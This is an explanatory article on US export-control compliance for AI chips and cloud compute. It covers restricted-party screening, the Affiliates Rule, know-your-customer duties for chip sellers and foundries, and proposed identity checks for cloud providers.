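# Denied party screening and know-your-customer rules for AI chips and cloud compute

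## The US restricted-party lists and how a buyer is checked against them

Denied party screening, also called restricted party screening, means checking everyone involved in a sale against a government's lists of people, companies and other organisations it restricts sales to. Exporters do this before they ship, and banks, freight companies and online marketplaces do it too, mostly with software. In the United States, the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury issue the lists. The lists most relevant to AI chips come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

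Screening checks only whether a name or address in the transaction appears on a list. A company that no agency has listed will pass, whatever it plans to do with the goods.

### What needs a licence

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most trade does not need a licence, meaning BIS's permission for a particular transaction, but the EAR require one for certain combinations of item, destination, recipient and use. The more sensitive items are on the Commerce Control List. All other items subject to the EAR are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

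The rules still apply after goods leave the United States. They cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties inside a single foreign country. In January 2026 BIS announced a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte, a German company, over transfers entirely within China. The goods went to SMIC Beijing, a chipmaker that BIS had listed in December 2020, between March 2021 and March 2022, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) explains that third parties made the transfers and BIS penalised Exyte for "causing" them.

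For AI chips, the need for a licence depends heavily on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each one separately. Manufacturers' datasheets already count both, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* lists about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit operations gives almost the same answer, since the chip does twice as many of them per second.

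NVIDIA (2024) advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and notes that the figures halve without it. TPP is calculated from the lower figure. Someone who multiplied the H100's advertised 1,979 by 16 would get about 31,700, twice the correct TPP, and the mistake could change how a licence application is reviewed. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved licence applications for China and Macau to case-by-case review for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is under both limits, but the wrong figure would put it over the TPP limit.

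The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the highest threshold in the control-list category that covers AI chips. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives those thresholds as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. BIS added further chip controls on November 16, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

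Export requirements depend partly on the chip and its destination and, for advanced chips, can also depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The restricted-party lists add requirements that depend on the specific parties to the transaction.

### What a match means

BIS keeps four lists, which it describes in its *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main sanctions list. The consequences of a match differ a good deal from list to list.

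| List | Who is on it | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (BIS) | Foreign parties that US agencies have reasonable cause to connect with activities against US national security or foreign policy, plus some bare addresses | The seller needs a licence for the items specified in that entry, which may be everything under the EAR. BIS most often starts from a presumption of denial |
| Denied Persons List (BIS) | People and companies whose export privileges BIS has taken away | The seller may not take part in any dealing that would breach the denial order |
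| Unverified List (BIS) | Parties whose bona fides BIS could not verify | The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping, cannot use licence exceptions, and needs a written statement from the party even where no licence applies |
| Military End-User List (BIS) | Foreign military end users that BIS has identified | The seller needs a licence for a specified set of items |
| Specially Designated Nationals List (OFAC) | People and organisations under US sanctions | US persons generally may not deal with them and must freeze their property. For some sanctions programmes the EAR require a licence too |

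The Entity List is the one that restricts sales of ordinary goods. Coastal PVA, a small supplier to the chip industry, sold about $400,000 worth of brushes, classified as EAR99, to two listed SMIC companies between 2021 and 2024, mostly through distributors. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the sales. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports the allegation that Coastal either had no formal compliance procedures or did not know about the licence requirement. BIS (2026) also imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials for exporting chip-making equipment to a listed party.

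The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration merges these lists and several smaller ones into a free file, described in its *Consolidated Screening List*, so that exporters don't have to search each list separately. The agency updates the file every morning and offers a search page, a download and a data feed that companies can build into their own software. The file has no legal force of its own, so users must still check the official lists before they act on a result.

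It holds only US lists, so a seller with obligations in Britain or the European Union has to check British or EU lists separately. Commercial products add those lists, and Sanctions Checklist's *Denied Persons List & BIS Export Control Lists* (2026) advertises a search that also covers United Nations, Australian, Canadian and Swiss data. BIS warns that its Military End-User List is not exhaustive, so exporters have to work out for themselves whether an unlisted buyer meets the definition of a military end user.

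### One screening from start to finish

Suppose a US distributor receives an order for servers from a reseller in Hong Kong. A freight forwarder will collect them, a warehouse will receive them, and a company called Kuznecov Systems will use them. (All the names are invented.)

The distributor has to screen all of these parties, not just Kuznecov. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) includes purchasers, intermediate consignees such as forwarding agents, ultimate consignees and end users among the parties to a transaction. A listed freight forwarder triggers the licence requirement even when the final customer is blameless.

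Screening software then compares the buyer's name with the names on the lists. An exact search for "Kuznecov" would miss an entry for "Kuznetsov", though both are reasonable ways of writing the same Russian name in Latin letters. The software therefore uses fuzzy matching, often by counting edits. The Consolidated Screening List uses Damerau–Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. Stuart Ridgway of the International Trade Administration illustrated the four permitted changes with the word "star", which becomes "stir" by substitution, "stars" by insertion, "tar" by deletion and "tsar" by swapping neighbouring letters. Each result is at distance 1 from "star".

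"Kuznetsov" becomes "Kuznecov" when the t is replaced with a c and the s is deleted, so the edit distance is 2. Whether the software reports a match depends on its settings. ComplyAdvantage's *What is Fuzziness?* describes a general edit-distance cap of one character per word, so the company's product would need another method, such as phonetic matching, to connect these two names. A looser cap would match them, but it would also match many unrelated names, just as it would match "star" with "tsar".

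Other tools score names differently. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the Treasury's search page combines a measure of shared characters (Jaro-Winkler) with one of similar sound (Soundex) and returns a score up to 100. Users choose the minimum score. OFAC declines to recommend one, saying that the facts of each search differ, so the seller has to make the main decision about accuracy.

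A person then reviews any possible match. BIS treats a near match as a red flag, a warning sign that obliges the seller to inquire, and suggests comparing addresses, company officers, business activities and contact details. If Kuznecov Systems is a dental software firm with different directors in a different city, the distributor can record the reasons and proceed with the sale. A different address alone does not rule out a match, because the licence requirement applies to a listed party wherever it operates. If the match is real, the distributor checks which items the entry covers, then applies for a licence or drops the sale.

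A screening result goes out of date quickly. A search for SMIC Beijing on the Entity List would have found nothing in November 2020, but the company was added the next month. A sensible seller screens each customer when it takes them on, at each order and just before shipment, and rescreens all its customers when the lists change.

### The false alarms

Most alerts are wrong, even with good software, because so few customers are on a list. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, 5 of them listed, and its software flags 90% of the listed customers and 2% of the rest. It would produce about 200 false alerts and four or five correct ones.

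- Listed customers flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Other customers flagged: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The compliance staff get about 204 alerts, of which 4 or 5 are real, or roughly one in 45. At ten minutes each, the alerts take 34 hours to review. By the hundredth false alarm, the reviewer has good reason to expect the next alert to be false too.

Stricter matching reduces the workload but misses more listed customers. If a stricter setting cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the catch rate to 70%, staff would see only about 50 false alerts, but the expected number of listed customers missed would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Filtering by country can also miss listed customers, since a listed company can order from another country.

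These numbers also slightly overstate how well screening works, because they only include customers missed through accidental misspellings. A buyer who wants to avoid the lists can register a new company under a new name, which a name search won't find at any setting.

### Teledyne FLIR and the listed addresses

On June 12, 2024, BIS began adding addresses to the Entity List without naming a company, to counter the use of disposable companies. The first eight addresses were in Hong Kong, and BIS associated them with significant transshipment of sensitive goods to Russia. The licence requirement applies to every company at a listed address, whatever its name.

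Addresses are harder to match than names. BIS expects exporters to treat "Suite 3, 4/F, 123 Main Street" and "Room 03, 4th Floor, 123 Main Street" as the same place, even though counting character edits would make them look very different. A missing building name makes no difference if the rest of the address is specific enough. Where spelling or room details leave real doubt, BIS tells exporters to assume a match.

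BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, dated February 26, 2026, describes how a US maker of thermal cameras exported to a listed address when its screening software was not ready for the new entries. Soon after BIS published the entries, Teledyne asked its screening vendor whether the software would cover them. The vendor replied that it knew about them and was addressing the matter internally, and around August it sent customers an alert. On eight occasions between June 19 and December 12, 2024, a Teledyne unit exported thermal cameras to one of the listed addresses, Room 803 in Chevalier House, Tsim Sha Tsui. The first shipment came a week after the listing took effect. An employee noticed a notification for the address only in February 2025, and the company then reported itself.

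The $1 million penalty covered 19 violations, and only these eight concerned the address. Nine others arose from undervaluing the US content of cameras that went from Sweden to China, one from a pricing arrangement partly designed to evade the licence rules, and one from missing records. The case therefore doesn't show what the penalty would be for an address failure on its own, but it does show that asking the vendor the right question was no defence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) advises exporters not to rely on name screening alone and says that address entries often need manual review.

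### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary, which was largely permitted for most of the Entity List's history. The restrictions covered a listed company's branches, which are legally part of it, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed that one too. BIS added subsidiaries to the list one at a time, and listed companies could keep creating new ones.

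The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, replaced this with an ownership test. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, alone or together. The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and part of the Treasury's sanctions list.

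If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a third company, that company comes under the rule because their combined stake is 55%, even though neither owner controls it alone. If the owners face different licence requirements, the stricter set applies.

**A half-owned company that half-owns another.** Listed company L owns 50% of M, and M owns 50% of N. M is therefore restricted, and its 50% stake in N makes N restricted too. L's indirect interest in N is only 25%, but the rule applies the 50% test separately at each level instead of multiplying the shares. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, writes in its *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* that the test "resets" at each level.

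If one listed company owns 49% of a buyer and no other listed party owns any of it, the rule does not extend the restrictions to the buyer. BIS regards a significant minority holding as a red flag, however, so the seller has to look further, and BIS can still list the buyer by name. If any other party that counts under the rule owned another 1%, the total would reach 50% and the restrictions would apply.

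BIS justified the rule by arguing that the old approach made evasion easier and kept its staff busy writing new entries. It also argued that the burden would be modest, because OFAC had long applied the same 50% test to sanctioned owners and exporters should already have been tracing ownership for that purpose. It expected only about 170 additional licence applications a year from the core changes to the Entity List.

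That last figure understates the work, because a seller has to investigate the owners of many customers to find the few that need a licence. BIS conceded that this takes longer than searching for names, especially when a listed owner is privately held. The Consolidated Screening List would no longer list everyone subject to Entity List requirements. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake about a shareholding can still be a violation. A seller that knows a customer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of its stake must resolve the question, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that the rule took effect immediately, apart from a limited temporary licence, and affected businesses without ready access to ownership information.

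The objection about burden is serious, but it is mostly an argument for better ownership data and a longer lead time. A separate weakness of the 50% threshold is that a company on a restricted-party list can cut its stake in another firm to 49% and keep much of its influence over it. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

The United States suspended the rule after six weeks, before there was much evidence either way. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States agreed to a one-year suspension, and China in return agreed to suspend the rare earth export controls it had announced in October, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) recounts. The suspension began on November 10, 2025 and covers affiliates in every country, not only Chinese ones, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces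 One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

The affiliates rule is still suspended. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it through January 10, 2027. China extended several of its own suspensions by two months at the same time. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

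As of early December 2026, none of the companies in the three cases needs a licence merely because a company on the Entity List owns part of it. If the owners were on the Treasury's sanctions list, ownership alone would restrict the first two companies, because OFAC's own 50% rule remains in force. The suspension also does not protect a subsidiary that buys on its listed parent's behalf. BIS says that a company acting as an agent or front for a listed party is probably already breaking the law, and it encourages sellers who know they are dealing with an affiliate to make sure the goods will not reach the parent.

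## Know-your-customer duties when AI chips are sold

List searches miss newly registered companies, so BIS also expects chip sellers to "know their customer" (KYC), which means finding out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips.

A hypothetical company, Selat Compute, registered in Kuala Lumpur four months ago and wants to buy 200 servers with eight AI chips in each. It has a rented office, no known customers and no data centre. The seller has to decide whether the order makes sense.

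### Knowledge, red flags and self-blinding

A seller's duties depend heavily on what it knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as actual knowledge, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller ignores warning signs.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes two practical duties that BIS's KYC guidance adds. (Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Avellar is an independent researcher.) The seller must inquire when there is a red flag. Typical red flags are an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs and a configuration that wouldn't work in the declared location. The seller also may not "self-blind", or avoid information that would give it knowledge, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the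 goods for.

BIS added guidance specifically for AI chips in May 2025. It lists new red flags in transactions and customers' behaviour, along with recommended checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

Selat ordered 1,600 chips but has nowhere to run them, which is a red flag. The seller should ask where the servers will go, who is paying and who will use them. A signed lease on a data centre with enough power would help answer the first question. If the seller doesn't ask and the servers end up in China, its failure to ask is evidence that it knew.

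The duty works less well against a careful front company, which can rent real data centre space and order a plausible number of servers. Avellar and Grunewald write that exporters now check customers mostly by collecting documents: the business name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some exporters also compare these with local business registries. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the customer, and the exporter assessing it earns money if the sale goes ahead.

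### Who is liable for a resold chip

AI chips often change hands several times. Nvidia sells some directly to end users, but others go through server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or through distributors. The few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end users. They supply a much larger and more scattered group of resellers around the world.

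A seller can break a licence requirement by making an honest mistake about its own customer, but it is less responsible for what happens after that customer resells the goods. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a later diversion unless they had knowledge that the reseller intended it.

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a distributor. The distributor supplies a Singapore reseller, which sells the servers to Selat, and Selat sends them to China without a licence. The reseller deals directly with Selat, so it has the best chance of noticing that something is wrong. Nvidia may never hear of Selat. The distributor would also be liable if its staff had learned that the reseller planned to supply China.

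The reseller and Selat are foreign, but the EAR still apply to them because the controls cover the goods wherever they go. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own. In criminal cases, the Justice Department must indict people and have them extradited, and tracing the goods may require company records that can be obtained only with a foreign government's help. So the companies that know most about the end user are often the hardest for the United States to investigate.

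### The headquarters test

The headquarters test restricts many companies that are not on any list. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

If a Singapore holding company owns Selat, and a Shenzhen company owns the holding company, the seller needs a licence. The suspended 50% ownership test wouldn't apply to Selat even if it were in force, because it covers only companies owned by listed parties.

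BIS introduced the headquarters test in an October 2023 rule that took effect that November. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarised the rule at the time. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, moved the requirement for the most tightly controlled chips into a different section of the EAR. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* reports that exporters then did not know whether the older headquarters test had been suspended too.

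BIS answered on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the test had applied since November 2023, and that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered it. BIS did not make legitimate data centre operators switch off chips they already had, at least "until further notice". On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

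Officials in the administration disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington two days before the guidance. The memo alleged that BIS's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, although only about a year passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance. Officials feared that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) regarded the guidance as more a clarification than a new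 restriction, while Beijing criticised it.

BIS has the better legal argument, since the headquarters test was more than a year old when the AI Diffusion Rule moved it. But a seller who believed the test had lapsed had little reason to ask who owned a Malaysian or Singaporean customer. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* repeats one unnamed source's guess that Chinese companies obtained "hundreds of thousands" through foreign subsidiaries. The number refers to chips in the headline but servers in the text, a large difference because one server holds several chips. The guess also covers purchases that the buyers and sellers may have thought were legal, so it isn't an estimate of smuggling.

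In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and restated the headquarters test. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The same rule added licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Malaysia is one of them, so Selat's order would now need a licence even if its owners were Malaysian.

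### Selling H200s to China

The January 2026 rule that introduced case-by-case review allowed companies to sell some advanced chips to China with a licence if the chips fall under its limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

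Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. It would therefore review an application to send H200s to Selat's parent in Shenzhen case by case, but would start from a presumption of denial if the same chips were going to Selat in Kuala Lumpur.

To qualify, the exporter has to make nine certifications. Several concern the buyer and the buyer's own customers, because a Chinese data centre may rent its chips to other companies over the internet. The exporter must:

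- get a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping military users, Entity List companies and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and pass it to BIS
- list all intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela
- verify that a buyer renting out the chips won't transfer the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission
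- describe the physical security at the buyer's site

BIS asks for more information here than it does for an ordinary sale, and it gets a named list of users to check. The weakness is that the exporter depends on the Chinese buyer for the list and for an honest account of the buyer's procedures. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

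The hardware check is stronger because it doesn't depend on the buyer, though it can't show who will use the chips. Before each shipment, a US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm that the chips, such as H200s, perform as the application says. The laboratory tests a sample that it chooses from the batch. The test must take place in the United States, so foreign-made chips have to enter the country before they go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds in parallel with the rule.

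The total computing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received since that model went on sale. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders.

BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That is less than the 29.7 minutes it allows for an ordinary application, and it seems far too low for one that must explain a foreign data centre's customer checks and list its remote users.

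### The foundry rule

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) to produce it. The foundry then has to work out what the chip is for and who is behind the design.

In January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring foundries and packaging companies, which encase and test the finished silicon, to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). The presumption covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A foundry therefore needs a positive reason to treat such a chip as uncontrolled, whereas an ordinary seller may proceed if it finds no red flag.

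The rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised" under the rule.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and makes certain attestations about it.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved does the work and confirms that the chip has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.

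The first route depends on vetting the designer, while the other two mostly depend on the chip. A designer that BIS had never vetted could therefore get a small enough chip made through the second or third route. Avellar and Grunewald note that foundries also have to send BIS quarterly reports with KYC information about some of their designer customers.

The November 2026 rule closed the second and third routes to many designers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that access to these routes now depends on where the designer is and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, both routes are closed to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, designers with parents there, and designers in Singapore,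 Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The newspaper says the rule targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that get AI chips manufactured in South Korea or Taiwan while staying under the transistor limit.

Honest small designers in the five countries lose the same routes. They now need approved or authorised status, and BIS had already issued a rule in April that moved the deadline for approval applications to December 31, 2026 (BIS, 2026). South Korean companies also stand to lose business because six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using the foundries Samsung and TSMC. According to the article, the change is likely to hurt Chinese AI model developers but benefit China's own chip designers, foundries and equipment makers.

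### The Super Micro indictment

In 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, the US server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The indictment also alleges that the defendants deceived on-site inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China.

KYC rules rely on the seller to screen out risky customers. If the allegations are true, senior people at the seller were part of the scheme, so a duty to inquire would have done little because they already knew the answer. The case supports having someone outside the company check its work. A single indictment can't show how common such schemes are. Prosecutions are also a poor measure of how well customer checks work, because checks that stop a sale early rarely lead to a court case.

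### Enhanced checks and independent audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose two additions they think BIS could introduce within about a year. The first is a deeper KYC check for high-risk sales, such as orders that don't fit the customer's business. The exporter or an outside auditor would collect the customer's registration number, its full ownership structure with percentages, the names of its directors and main shareholders, the intended use and the address where the chips will run. The exporter or auditor would also screen the customer against the US lists and use specialised software to search corporate records for hidden links to restricted companies. The exporter would then file a standard form with BIS stating that it had checked the owners and resolved any red flags.

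This would probably find Selat's Shenzhen parent if the Singapore holding company's records named it, but would probably fail if a local resident held the shares on the parent's behalf and no public record showed the arrangement. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the quality of the data limits how well the software works.

The second proposal is an audit of the exporter's checks. Accredited auditors or software providers would produce a KYC report on every customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year, which the exporter would upload. A BIS system would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records and flag any large customer without a report. BIS staff would review the high-risk cases.

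The audit is the more useful proposal. An exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting a large customer, but comparing its reports with shipping records could reveal the omission. This would work best for direct exports from the United States. A sale between foreign resellers may not generate a US export filing, so there would be less to compare where the supply chain is hardest to follow. An auditor paid by the exporter would also have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would need to be willing to withdraw accreditation.

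Avellar and Grunewald rate both measures "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that each provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could still get around it. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than tests. For example, they rate on-site inspections "high", even though the Super Micro indictment describes an inspection that allegedly failed.

The proposals' costs are also hard to estimate, because Avellar and Grunewald assessed them only qualitatively and left BIS to decide how many chips would trigger an audit. A low threshold would catch buyers who split their orders but would require many more reports. The proposals deliberately give most of the work to exporters and auditors because BIS, as of July 2026, had a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The $450 million that the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall.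 BIS would still have to build the filing system, accredit the auditors and investigate what they found. The reports would be of little use if BIS couldn't follow up on them.

Even a perfect check before the sale doesn't cover what happens to the chips afterwards. A customer can pass honestly and then resell the servers, or change owners a year later. Location verification could help detect resale. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be. Nvidia is developing a version. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The method can't track chips still in transit or in a warehouse, and it doesn't identify who is using a chip remotely.

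## Proposals that cloud providers identify their customers

Selat Compute could avoid most of these checks by renting chips instead of buying them. A cloud customer uses the chips over the internet and never takes delivery of them, so there was usually no export to license. As late as May 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips even in data centres inside the United States, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). BIS's November 2026 rule now requires export licences for some data centres that serve Chinese companies. Earlier proposals would instead have made cloud companies check their customers much as banks do.

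### The banking model

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe the duties that US law places on banks. A bank must:

- identify its customers and keep records of what it finds
- find their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company
- assess each customer's risk and look harder at the riskier ones
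- monitor accounts after opening them
- report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury

Banks largely ignored their reporting duties at first because regulators did not enforce them between 1972 and 1985. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but customers became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums across several days or accounts, which is known as structuring. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

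### Two aims

People propose know-your-customer rules for cloud providers for two reasons, which call for different checks. Some want to keep restricted foreign parties from using AI chips through the cloud, and some want a government to know who is training the most capable AI models.

To keep restricted parties out, a cloud provider must know who its customers are and who owns them, including fairly small customers such as a Chinese university on a restricted party list that rents 50 chips. To find the developers of the most capable models, the provider needs to know only which customers use the most computing power, and it can ignore nearly everyone else. Those heavy users include large American AI companies, which hardly matter for keeping restricted parties out.

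### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The US proposals began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them briefly and moved on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added requirements concerning foreign resellers and large AI training runs.

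BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. It covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own software.

If Selat had applied for an account with a US provider under this rule, the provider would have collected Selat's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses it used to access the account. The provider would also have identified anyone who owned at least 25% of Selat or had substantial control over it. It could have chosen how to verify this information, as long as it formed a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. It would have kept the records for two years after Selat closed the account or last used it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it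 considered checking them too burdensome.

The ownership test was a poor fit for export controls because only an individual could be a beneficial owner. If thousands of shareholders owned Selat's parent in Shenzhen, perhaps none would hold 25%, and the provider might record an executive's name but not the parent's. Even a provider that discovered the parent could have kept Selat as a customer, because the rule barred foreign customers only if the provider couldn't verify them or the Commerce Department imposed a "special measure" against a particular person or country after an investigation.

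Resellers buy cloud capacity and sell it on, so the original provider may never deal with the user. The proposal treated US resellers as providers. US providers would have had to make sure that each of their foreign resellers ran its own identification programme to the same standard. A provider that knew a foreign reseller had not fixed a failure would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

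Providers would have had to certify each year that they had updated their programmes for new services and threats. They would also have had to track how often they failed to verify a customer and record what they did about it.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran a programme to detect and stop abuse. The Commerce Department would consider how well the programme worked, whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it shared threat information with other companies. Exempt providers would still have to report on AI training.

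A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction once it knew that the transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip and the security arrangements for the model's weights. Providers would also have to report less obvious arrangements, such as a US company investing in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits. BIS left the technical threshold to later rules. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

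### The objections, and what became of the rule

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. BIS said that the definition of IaaS included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, and the coalition's best argument was that broad readings could also take in blogging platforms and cloud storage. A provider also can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so providers would have to collect information from Americans too.

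The coalition also pointed out that the department had almost no evidence that identity checks would reduce hacking. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in September 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce it and might cause friction with allies. BIS acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a precise monetary value on the benefits.

This argument is persuasive when applied to hackers, who can rent a cheap server for a few hours with a stolen identity. It is much weaker for AI training, where the customer needs thousands of chips for months and usually has to negotiate a contract.

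BIS's estimates of the cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, mainly because it didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed that checking each customer would take 20 minutes, which the coalition put at $39. The coalition compared this with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on a KYC review, or 13 to 115 times as much. A provider with 10,000 new foreign customers a year would spend $390,000 at $39 each, but at least $5 million at the banks' rates.

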